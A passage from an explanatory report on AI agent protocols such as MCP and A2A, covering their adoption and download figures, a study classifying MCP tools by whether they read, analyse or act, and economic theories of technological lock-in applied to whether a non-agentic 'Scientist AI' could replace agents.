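  "data": {
    "statement": "XY123 arrives over 30 minutes late on 2026-11-12",
    "probability": 0.2
  }
}
```

A script can compare 0.2 with a threshold, but the card has no standard place to specify that the answer will contain a field called `probability`, so the script's author has to find this out elsewhere. The client can also request a particular structure. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of support tickets and attaches a schema for the answer. The server returns the JSON as text, which the client has to parse.

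The third option is an extension, an addition to the protocol that a server can list on its card. The specification gives the example of an extension that attaches sources to a research summary. Forecasting services could agree on a similar one for probabilities, and every client that supported it could then find them. Other clients might ignore the extension and read only the rest of the answer. A provider could prevent this by marking the extension as required, since the server must then return an error to any client that hasn't declared support for it. The provider would lose those clients, but they couldn't present its estimates as facts.

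### Huawei's assistant and WeChat

Tencent has begun to let the assistants built into Chinese phones place calls and send messages through its messaging app, WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. It calls the feature A2A. *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages* (Li, 2026) lists Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo as partners. Shenzhen Government Online describes Huawei's assistant, Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese), as the core of HarmonyOS 7, the company's operating system.

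A Huawei owner could ask Celia to video-call her mother, and Celia would pass the instruction to WeChat. According to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能*, a Chinese news report of 4 June 2026, WeChat carries out the instruction and returns the result, and a "dual authorisation" mechanism protects user data. Honor's phones already had the feature by then, but Tencent was still working with Huawei to introduce it.

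Tencent has opened only a small part of WeChat to the assistant, which can start a voice or video call or send a message to a named contact. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *騰訊攜手機業升級AI功能 外界推測為自研智慧助理鋪路*, adds that the assistant can search for contacts, and stresses that the feature doesn't open WeChat's services in general.

The feature may not use the protocol described above. In these reports, Tencent refers to an "A2A collaboration mechanism" but doesn't mention Agent Cards or the Linux Foundation's standard, so the mechanism may be a private interface with the same name. The feature is still a useful example of what an operating system's assistant hands to an application.

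Despite its name, Agent2Agent doesn't require either side to be an agent. A fixed program can call a named contact, because that is a single operation. Celia has to understand the spoken request, but phones could dial contacts by voice long before they had AI agents.

The main alternative to A2A, having an assistant operate apps through their screens, depends much more on agents. In late 2025, ByteDance and ZTE released a prototype phone, the nubia M153, whose assistant used apps by reading the screen and simulating taps. *荣耀YOYO与微信携手，A2A模式能否改写手机AI合作格局？* (王, 2026) reports that WeChat, the payment app Alipay and several large banks soon restricted the assistant. Such an assistant must work through an app one screen at a time and choose what to press next. An interface with a few fixed commands is easier for a non-agentic assistant to use, provided the app's owner allows it to connect.

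That permission can be hard to get. 聯合新聞網 reports that an earlier version of the WeChat feature ended because phone makers refused to give WeChat their users' raw voice recordings and voiceprints. The new version went ahead after WeChat gave way, according to a source familiar with the matter.

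## How widely are they used, and for what?

MCP is heavily used, especially by programmers. Its software libraries were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. A2A has well over a hundred corporate supporters, but the main public figures for it are counts of supporters, not of work done with it. Most public MCP tools only read or analyse data, but tools that can change something account for most downloads.

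### From launch to requirement

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, added support in March 2025, so a server written for Claude could also work with software built on OpenAI's models. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also adopted MCP by early 2026.

Independent developers sometimes released tools before the AI companies did. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat application in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

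Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 supporting organisations and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A by August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporters by April 2026, including Cisco, Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Amazon had also built A2A into the cloud services their customers use to create and run agents.

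A company can announce support for A2A without ever sending an A2A message. The Linux Foundation reported that companies were using the protocol in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but gave no figures. It also cited more than 22,000 GitHub stars, which are closer to bookmarks than to a measure of use. Membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, is similarly weak evidence, because an organisation can join without running an MCP server. The foundation had 305 members by October, including the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

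On 24 November 2026, Google opened eight MCP servers to all customers, covering Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other parts of Workspace, its office software. From 1 February 2027, it will require AI agents to access Workspace through those servers or a command-line tool, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Conventional applications can keep using Google's existing interfaces.

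*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the clause in Google's terms, which covers any tool driven by "an AI model or service employing an AI model". The rule would therefore apparently apply even to a non-agentic system that read someone's calendar. Google will also require outside agents to use their own type of OAuth credentials, so that administrators can tell them from ordinary software. MCP has no field for that distinction, and Google is adding it through the login system.

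### Downloads

The largest figures for MCP are for downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to write clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports 5 billion downloads in total, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Monthly downloads rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later.

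Download counts for the months in between are not fully consistent. AI Central gives 97 million for February 2026, but only for the Python and TypeScript libraries. For July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives more than 400 million, while ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade article, reports nearly 500 million, citing the maintainers' announcement. The sources may have counted different libraries or different weeks. Either way, downloads grew several times over within the year.

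The number of downloads can differ greatly from the number of users. A programmer whose code runs on a fresh virtual machine ten times a day might generate 300 downloads in a month, while somebody who installs a server once and uses it all year generates one. Installing a finished server usually also downloads the SDK it was written with, which adds to the SDK's count even though nobody has written anything new. Part of the growth may come from coding agents that set up new machines for themselves.

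### Calls

Calls are much better evidence of use, because a call happens only when a system tries to use a tool, but few companies publish how many they handle. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, and they more than doubled in August alone. The foundation gives no absolute number, so calls could have grown from 1,000 to 98,000 or from 10 million to 980 million.

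During those months, OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find and extending ChatGPT's MCP support to tools that take actions, so people who already wanted such tools could now get them. One request can produce several calls, too. If someone asks ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting, it may check the calendar, search Slack and email for recent messages, and open documents in Google Drive.

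Other companies gave the foundation's writers more specific figures. Resend, which sends email on behalf of other companies' software, handled more than a million MCP calls in a month. Railway, a hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500 per cent between July and August, and that many of their calls deployed software or fetched logs. ITmedia reports that staff at the photo-sharing company Pinterest use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month, which the company estimates saves 7,000 hours of work. That is about six minutes saved per use, which is plausible for looking something up or filing a routine request.

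These companies had good news to share, so they don't represent everyone who runs a server, but their figures do show that MCP carries real traffic. The Linux Foundation's April announcement gave no comparable count for A2A, and the number of supporters, 150, doesn't measure how much the protocol is used.

### How Stein counted the tools

None of these totals distinguishes a call that reads a calendar from one that withdraws money from a bank account. The best evidence on what the calls do comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who studied public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

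Stein searched GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and added entries from Smithery, a public registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no stars, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check that each remaining entry was a working type of server and not, say, a tutorial. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

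The same model sorted the tools into three types, following categories from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

- Perception tools read data, as when a tool searches Ticketmaster for concert tickets.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or help to plan, as a calculator or a simulation does.
- Action tools change something outside the AI system, as when a tool sends cryptocurrency.

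One server can contain more than one type. A file server may offer `read_file`, a perception tool, next to `edit_file`, an action tool.

To check the labels, Stein had 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each sort 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.7, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would produce 40 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.7 means that they agreed 82 per cent of the time.

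So the three types are reasonably clear to human readers. Stein also labels tools as narrow, meaning they work with one program or data source, or general-purpose, such as a web browser. This label is less reliable, since the model and the human judges agreed on it 72 per cent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3.

### More tools that read, more downloads of tools that act

For a measure of popularity, Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the public libraries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software. Over the whole period, the two ways of counting gave nearly opposite results:

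| Type | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Those companies' servers strongly affect the overall share because they received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, despite holding under 5 per cent of the tools.

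The counts differ because the first column counts every tool equally, however often it is downloaded. Suppose that 100 developers each publish a server with one tool for reading weather forecasts, and each server gets ten downloads. Another developer publishes a browser server with 20 tools for actions such as clicking and typing, and it gets 5,000 downloads. Perception tools make up 83 per cent of the tools, but action tools get most of the downloads.

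The number of published tools is also becoming a poorer guide to demand, because writing one now takes little effort. Stein found signs of AI assistance, usually from Anthropic's Claude Code, in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. Over the same 13 months the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and many of them may have hardly any users.

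Browser and computer-control tools account for much of the difference in the real data. Early downloads were mostly of perception and reasoning tools. The share of action tools grew first through tools that connect to particular programs, and later through general-purpose tools that can operate a whole browser or desktop, such as Microsoft's server for its browser-automation software, Playwright. General-purpose servers made up 45 per cent of downloads over the period, and 94 per cent of those downloads involved action. By rough arithmetic, about two-thirds of all action downloads were for general-purpose tools. That fraction is uncertain because agreement on the "general-purpose" label was weak, though browsers are among the easier cases to classify.

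A browser tool counts as an action tool even when an agent uses it only to look something up. To find tomorrow's train times, for example, the agent may have to click on a menu, type in two stations and press a button, which changes only what is on the screen. Running a short program to add up a column of figures also counts as action. The 65 per cent therefore includes a good deal of looking up and calculating, not just actions such as sending money or deleting files.

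But an agent that can use a browser to look up a train can also use it to buy the ticket. Stein's categories describe what a tool allows, so they are better suited to assessing what agents could do than to measuring what they have done. For a non-agentic entrant, a browser server may be worth less than its popularity suggests, because something still has to decide where to click.

### Mostly software work

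Software development and other IT work accounts for about 67 per cent of the tools in the study and 90 per cent of server downloads. Business and financial work accounts for 18 per cent of the tools but only 5 per cent of the downloads. A typical action in this data is probably editing a file or testing a website.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. Most action tools matched occupations with mid-range scores, such as systems administration. Because the scores are for occupations rather than individual tools, a harmless tool for bankers can score higher than a dangerous one for clerks. Within medicine, for example, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

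Finance was the main exception to the general pattern, with far more action tools than expected. The number of public servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some of these handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse.

People have also built servers for work that makes up very little of the totals. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe one that lets a musician edit a track in Ableton Live by talking to an agent, and another that lets people direct robot dogs and industrial machines. The two maintainers chose these examples to celebrate MCP's second birthday, so they show its range better than its ordinary use.

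### How far to trust the download shares

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and those servers hold about a quarter of the tools. The registries record installations but not tool calls, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server.

This convention gives extra weight to servers with many tools. In the example above, the browser server's 5,000 downloads count as 100,000 uses, against 1,000 for all the weather servers together, so the action share is 99 per cent. It would be 83 per cent if each installation counted once. Somebody who installs a file server only to read files still adds to the total for editing them. The convention could also inflate the perception share if the popular data servers have longer lists of tools, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

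Hosted servers are a bigger gap in Stein's download figures. They run on a company's own machines, and users connect to them over the internet without downloading anything. The figures therefore miss anyone who switches on a ready-made connector in Claude's chat application. They also miss firms that use their own private tools. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what businesses run every day. Use counts from Smithery, which include hosted servers, support the warning. IT tools made up 80 per cent of uses there, against 90 per cent of downloads, so the download sample leans towards programmers.

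For servers created before October 2025, Stein applied the list of tools offered on 1 October to the server's whole history. If a server began with tools for reading and added tools for editing in the summer, its early downloads would be counted partly as action. This would make the early action share too high and the reported rise smaller than the real one.

Mistakes in the model's labels probably can't explain a rise of 38 percentage points. Errors made at a steady rate would blur the trend more than create it. The risk is a wrong label on one of the most popular servers, which could change the total more than hundreds of wrong labels on obscure tools. The companies' servers show the larger rise, which is reassuring because they are well known and relatively easy to check.

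Stein's study ends in February 2026, before most of MCP's downloads. Since then, hosted servers have taken on longer jobs. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets a server supply "skills", which are written instructions for multi-step work. Shopify uses it to help Claude design and update a merchant's online shop. According to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*, Anthropic now counts more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. If many of them work like Shopify's, the share of calls that take actions may have kept rising, but nobody has applied Stein's classification to these connectors.

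### Did MCP cause the shift towards action?

Stein's data can't show whether MCP caused the rise in action tools, because they begin in the month MCP was released and include only MCP tools. There is no earlier period or group of agents using other interfaces to compare with. The rise coincided with MCP's spread, but also with rapid improvement in the models. A browser is of little use to an agent that can't operate it reliably, so as models became better at operating computers, people would have wanted to give them browsers whatever protocol they used.

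The tools are often older than the protocol. Microsoft released Playwright in 2020 so that programmers could test websites automatically, and an agent that can write code can operate it without MCP. MCP reduced the effort, since a programmer can now add the Playwright server to Claude Code with one short command. This probably led some people to try a browser tool who wouldn't otherwise have bothered, though how many is unknown.

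Determining whether MCP caused the growth in action tools would require a count of what agents did through other interfaces over the same months. If the use of action tools had grown just as much outside MCP, the protocol would be an unlikely cause. Stein cites a partial substitute for that count from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. By late 2025, tool calls accounted for about 15 per cent of the text that models on OpenRouter processed. That suggests tool use was growing generally, but the figure doesn't separate reading from acting or MCP from other interfaces.

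Whoever runs a server also decides which tools it offers, and can limit the actions an agent takes through it. Smith found that Google's new Gmail server can search mail, read conversations, create drafts and apply labels, but most developers can't use it to send, reply or forward. Google has built tools for those jobs but restricts them to partners, which the protocol doesn't require.

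## How can an open standard lock in one kind of technology?

An open standard can lock in one kind of technology if most of the products built around the standard are useful only to that kind. Companies can still compete, and customers can still switch suppliers, without weakening the lock-in. Its strength depends on how many of those products a new kind of technology can use, and how much users of the new technology would miss the rest.

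### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It covers technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Network effects can cause this, as can experience with the technology. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers could learn from planes already flying.

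Here is the model with made-up numbers. A user values technology A at 8 and technology B at 10, plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted the one she chooses. She takes A if

8 + 0.1 × (A's adopters) > 10 + 0.1 × (B's adopters)

which is true once A's lead exceeds 20.

Half of all users share her tastes. The other half value A at 10 and B at 8, and they choose B only once its lead exceeds 20. In Arthur's model, the two groups arrive in random order, so the lead changes as if each arrival were a coin toss. Once either technology is 21 ahead, everybody chooses it and its lead can only grow. By the standard formula for coin tosses, reaching a lead of 21 takes 441 adopters on average. At the start, each technology is equally likely to win.

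Arthur thinks real cases are usually simpler. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions at the time. When those conditions change, users and their equipment have already adapted to it. Suppose 1,000 people adopted A when nothing else was for sale. When B arrives, the next user would get a benefit of 108 from A and only 10 from B. If the first 1,000 had chosen B, she could have had 110, which is 2 more than A gives her now. But if she chooses B by herself, she gets 98 less than she would from A. The worry about Scientist AI has this form, with agents as technology A.

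A government that prefers B has to act early. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade this user to take B when A is 21 ahead, but the subsidy would have to exceed 98 when A is 1,000 ahead.

In the model, a technology that starts out worse but improves faster can lose even though it would have ended up better. Suppose everybody values technology A at 10 plus 0.1 per adopter, and technology B at 8 plus 0.2 per adopter. The first user chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the second user, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 28 if they had all chosen it. Arthur suspects that this happened to the steam car. Petrol cars pulled ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars on sale. Later studies suggested that steam might have done as well or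 better with equal development, though Arthur is wary of such engineering claims.

Several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI poorly. He assumes that each user picks one technology and keeps it for good, but a company can change AI models within months or use two at once. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) calls the use of several systems "multi-homing" and lists it as a way around incompatibility. For example, a hospital could keep its agent for booking appointments and add a non-agentic system for estimating risks. Arthur also finds that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off.

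### The keyboard that any company could copy

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival machines soon avoided the jamming. Some of them had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

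David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and which people learned on Remington's layout. He identifies three features of the market that locked the layout in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth little to an office without a typist who knew its layout.
- Economies of scale: the more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it was to run an office on QWERTY machines, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it.
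- Quasi-irreversible investment: a typist who had learned one layout could not get the time back.

Typewriter manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not change their habits. The manufacturers still competed, and an office could replace a Remington with another company's machine in a day. This competition helped to spread QWERTY, because each new maker wanted to sell to typists who already used it. As offices became freer to change vendors, they also became more locked in to the layout.

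In the case of AI agents, the staff who have learned to hand whole jobs to an agent are a closer match for the typists than tool servers are. So are the approval rules and contracts that their employers have written around the agent. Developers have already written tens of thousands of tool servers, but Stein found that AI now helps to write many of the new ones, so rewriting one is probably getting easier. The staff's habits, the rules and the contracts would be just as hard to change if the agent reached its tools without MCP.

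### Do markets really get stuck?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that harmful lock-in is rare. Suppose a new technology is worth 2 more to each user than the old one. If switching costs each user 3, keeping the old one is the right decision, even if people regret how they ended up with it. If switching costs 1, everyone would gain if all users switched, and somebody can make money by organising the switch. For example, the new technology's owner could pay the first users to switch and recover the expense from later ones. Lock-in is therefore harmful only when switching is worth the cost but nobody can profit from organising it.

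This argument makes QWERTY look like a weaker example. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard recovered its cost within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, it is odd that hardly anyone retrained. David answers that an employer who paid for the training could lose the typist to another firm, but this doesn't explain why typists didn't pay for it themselves. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that Dvorak's layout was much better than QWERTY.

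Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, says critics also dispute the histories of VHS and Betamax video and of alternating and direct current, and he finds David's response "surprisingly weak and tentative". Spulber (2008) recalls that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its rivals, but it didn't. David had conceded in 1985 that his story couldn't show how much of the world works this way. In a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he argues that his critics have misunderstood the theory's implications for policy.

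The better replies are about how hard it is to organise a move. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes on the debate, describes users who would all prefer a new technology, but who each do best by keeping the old one while the others keep it. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show how this can delay a good technology when people move gradually, a result they call "excess inertia". The first to move are incompatible with everyone who hasn't moved yet, so they bear more than their share of the burden. The model also allows the opposite, "excess momentum", in which newcomers move to a new standard too readily because they ignore the users they leave stranded on the old one.

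Safety is another reason to doubt that the market would correct itself here. Someone who organises a switch to a better technology can profit only by charging those who benefit. If a non-agentic system reduces the chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers, its customers have little reason to pay extra for that, and the strangers aren't customers. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works best for video tapes and keyboards, where the people who choose the product get nearly all the benefit.

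### When both kinds can use the same tools

In Arthur's model, each technology gains only from its own adopters. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, ask what happens if rival products can work together. Many of the benefits they study come through complements, such as software for a computer. A popular computer gets more software because programmers write for the computers that people own. If two brands can run the same software, each brand's buyers also benefit from the other brand's customers.

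Several firms can make their products compatible by adopting a shared standard, or one firm can build an adapter by itself. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility and firms with small ones tend to want it. With an open protocol, a newcomer doesn't need the large firms' agreement on the format. For example, LawZero could write an MCP client for Scientist AI, though it would still need permission to use each private server.

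Adding compatibility to Arthur's choice rule shows what an open standard can and can't do. Neither paper makes this combination, which is an inference from both. Let A be an agent and B a non-agentic system. The user still values A at 8 and B at 10, but each of the N tools now adds a bonus of 0.1 to any system that can use it.

If both systems can use every tool, A is worth 8 + 0.1N and B is worth 10 + 0.1N. Both get the same bonus, so B wins however large N becomes and however long A has been on sale. An early lead in tools therefore doesn't protect an agent if its rival can use all the same tools.

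Now suppose that B can use only a share *s* of the tools. B is worth 10 + 0.1*s*N, and A wins when

(1 − *s*)N > 20

A wins once there are more than 20 tools that only A can use. If B can use 90 per cent of the tools, it wins when there are 100 tools and loses when there are 300. With 10,000 tools, B would need to be able to use at least 99.8 per cent of them to win.

This last result is hard to believe, because nobody needs 10,000 tools. A firm's first calendar tool may be very useful, but its fifth adds almost nothing. Katz and Shapiro assume that each addition to a network raises its value, but by less than the one before, and that the increase eventually approaches zero. One simple formula with this property values *n* usable tools at 10*n* ÷ (*n* + 100). The first tool is still worth about 0.1, but 100 tools are worth 5, 1,000 are worth 9.1, and the total never exceeds 10.

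| Share of tools B can use | If every tool adds 0.1 | If extra tools add less and less |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | A wins above 200 tools | B always wins |
| 50% | A wins above 40 | B always wins |
| 25% | A wins above 26 | A wins from 42 to 958, then B wins |
| 10% | A wins above 22 | A wins from 30 to 3,370, then B wins |
| 0% | A wins above 20 | A wins above 25 |

Under the second assumption, even a fairly low share is enough, because B's users eventually have all the tools they want. A's advantage lasts under both assumptions only in the bottom row, where the newcomer can't use any of the existing tools. A common format can move a newcomer out of that row, which is the strongest argument that MCP makes agents replaceable.

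But the table treats tools as interchangeable. If B can use every tool that reads a calendar but none that books a flight, it can't help a traveller who needs a ticket. The share has to be measured separately for each job, and for some jobs it could be close to zero.

The result depends just as much on the 2-point preference for B. Buyers who ignore the safety benefits to strangers may value the two systems equally at the start. In that case, A wins under either assumption whenever B can use fewer tools than A.

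B's share can also change with the market. Developers write tools for the customers they have, so if nearly every caller is an agent, they may stop offering simple functions that return data and offer tools that do whole jobs instead. B's share would then fall even though the standard stayed open. It could rise if a public body paid for the tools that B lacks, which would often be cheaper than subsidising B's users because one tool can serve all of them.

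### A fixed interface and what it leaves free

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explain in *Design Rules* (2000) why dividing a product into modules speeds up its development. Engineers agree on how the parts will fit together, and each team can then redesign its own part without consulting the others. Their main example is IBM's System/360 family of computers. Other companies learned its interfaces and sold disk drives that customers could use in place of IBM's.

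Railways show that a fixed interface can make some parts easier to replace and others harder. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, observes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. Railways kept their gauges while they replaced steam engines with diesel and electric ones, so the locked-in standard let a new kind of engine take over. But parts that fit together are hard to change one at a time. David recalls an older economist's complaint that Britain's goods wagons, adequate when the railways were young, had become too small.

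Under MCP, a developer can replace the model in the host, or rewrite the server in another language, without changing the other side of the interface. But MCP fixes how the work is divided. The caller decides what to do, and the server does it. An ordinary tool call carries out the action. A non-agentic system built to predict consequences might be more useful if it could first get a preview of what the call would change, but the server's developer has to build that preview into the tool. If thousands of developers don't, the system will have less information for its predictions.

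*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) warns of a related danger, "agentic ossification", in which companies standardise the interfaces of AI agents before anyone understands the long-term consequences. The paper is about robots, vehicles and medical devices, which stay in service for years while the AI models inside them change within weeks. Its argument is weaker for office software, which the owner can update overnight, but a hospital or bank may take years to approve a change in procedure.

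### What the internet's protocols kept out

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the first protocol of ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, assumed that every machine belonged to a single uniform network. It couldn't cope with new radio and satellite networks, which had different delays and sent data in packets of different sizes. TCP/IP could, and it permanently replaced the old protocol on ARPANET on 1 January 1983. Everybody could switch on the same day because ARPANET was still small enough and its funding was centralized enough.

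No later replacement has been so quick. TCP/IP defeated OSI partly because it already had users, and IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, has since had the same trouble as OSI. Engineers standardised IPv6 in 1998, and it still serves only about half of internet users. It isn't compatible with the old version, so early adopters paid for equipment that could reach few others. This is close to the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner describe.

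TCP/IP locked in very little about what people send over it. It carries email, web pages and video calls, and engineers didn't have to replace it for each new application. A standard can therefore be nearly impossible to remove and still leave the products built on it replaceable. MCP's messages are more specific than packets of data because they describe tools and calls to them, so MCP probably restricts what people can build on it more than TCP/IP does.

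The internet's security record is more worrying for anyone who hopes to add a safety check later. Its first users were academics who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, had a standard by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular sites still did not use it by default. Website owners had to buy a certificate and go through a difficult installation to use HTTPS, and they lost little by going without it.

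Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making web encryption normal. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and simple to get, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required its own sites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. They suggest similar measures for MCP, such as free automatic security scans and a default warning when an agent connects to an unverified server.

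A guardrail built on Scientist AI might follow the same course. The agent's owner would spend money and time on it, while much of the benefit would go to other people. If companies get used to running agents without one, free software, default settings or a legal requirement may be needed to get them to add it. There may be little time to do this cheaply. MCP had more than 70,000 candidate servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach as many connected machines.

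The comparison with HTTPS is limited, however, because the software for HTTPS worked long before most websites adopted it, and the delay came from cost and habit. Bucknall and colleagues note that many of the ways agents go wrong don't yet have a dependable technical solution. Guardrails for agents could therefore arrive late because researchers haven't finished them, rather than because of lock-in.

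### Is MCP itself locked in?

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers removed the opening handshake and sessions from the protocol, which they could not have done if the standard were fully locked in. But few developers had relied on sessions, so removing them was relatively easy.

Features with more users have been harder to remove. MCP's early rules for logging in to a server relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an application register itself with a server it has never used before. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6 per cent of the servers tested had a flaw in how they handled it. The November 2025 version of MCP introduced a replacement but kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

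In April 2026 the company OX Security reported another weakness. When a host starts a server on the user's own computer, MCP's standard libraries pass a command from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who can change the file can run any program. One proposed fix was to restrict hosts to starting verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP treats the settings file as trusted, so the host's developer is responsible for protecting it. The proposed fix would also have stopped every existing server of this type from starting until its author published a new description of it. Such changes become harder to make as developers write more servers.

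Leaving MCP for a rival would be harder than revising it. Anyone may copy the specification and develop it separately, but Bucknall and colleagues think a competing version is probably infeasible because most of the companies that might back one already support MCP. Gradient Flow's newsletter about the early protocols, *The Protocol Foundation*, also predicted that rivals would have to work with MCP instead of displacing it. It gave persistent session IDs as one reason agents needed more than ordinary web interfaces. MCP has since dropped those IDs and agents still use it, so agents evidently needed the IDs less than the newsletter suggested.

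Gradient Flow advises companies to keep the code that deals with the protocol separate from everything else, so that replacing it later is "a swap, not a rewrite". A company that does this can switch easily even if the industry as a whole is locked in.

### What agents could use instead

Agents have at least four alternatives to MCP, and some of these suit non-agentic systems better than others.

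The oldest option is to call an API directly. A model that can write code can read a service's documentation and write the request itself. Ordinary software has always used APIs, so they don't favour agents. However, somebody has to learn the details of each one.

Command-line tools are programs that a user runs by typing a line of text. Coding agents can run them the way programmers do. Scripts can run them too, but may have trouble with the many tools whose output is written for people.

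A skills file contains written instructions for a job but doesn't connect to anything, so an agent that follows one to prepare a company's accounts needs another way to access the accounts. Because the file lists steps, it is most useful to a system that carries them out. A non-agentic system could still use the file to check whether an agent had followed it.

Computer control lets a model operate programs through the screen, by moving a pointer and typing. It works even when a service's owner provides no interface for software. It depends most on the system's ability to choose one action after another, as the nubia phone's assistant had to.

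If MCP disappeared, agents could still work. Developers would lose time writing connectors, and people who can't program would lose the ready-made connectors in their chat applications. But most of the reasons a company keeps using agents would remain, including the models' abilities, the staff's habits and the tools, many of which are older than MCP.

Without MCP, a non-agentic system might lose more than agents would, because its developers would have fewer customers to fund separate connectors. AI systems might be able to reach services without a good API only through computer control. On this reasoning, MCP adds little to agents' lock-in and makes it cheaper for their rivals to enter the market. Coding agents weaken both effects because they can write connectors for anyone, including the developers of a non-agentic system.

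MCP could matter more where a service's owner requires it. Under Google's coming rule for Workspace, a new kind of AI system will have to use MCP or Google's command-line tool to read a calendar, and will be limited to the functions Google offers through them. Its developers could connect it in an afternoon to the interface that conventional software uses, but Google's terms would forbid this.

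## Could a non-agentic system take an agent's place?

Scientist AI could take an agent's place in jobs that end with an answer, and in routine jobs whose steps a programmer can fix in advance. For open-ended jobs, such as arranging a trip, other software would have to choose actions and carry them out. That would make the whole system an agent, and the published safety argument for Scientist AI doesn't cover such systems.

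### The Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general plan for the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that the design's central part would be safe.

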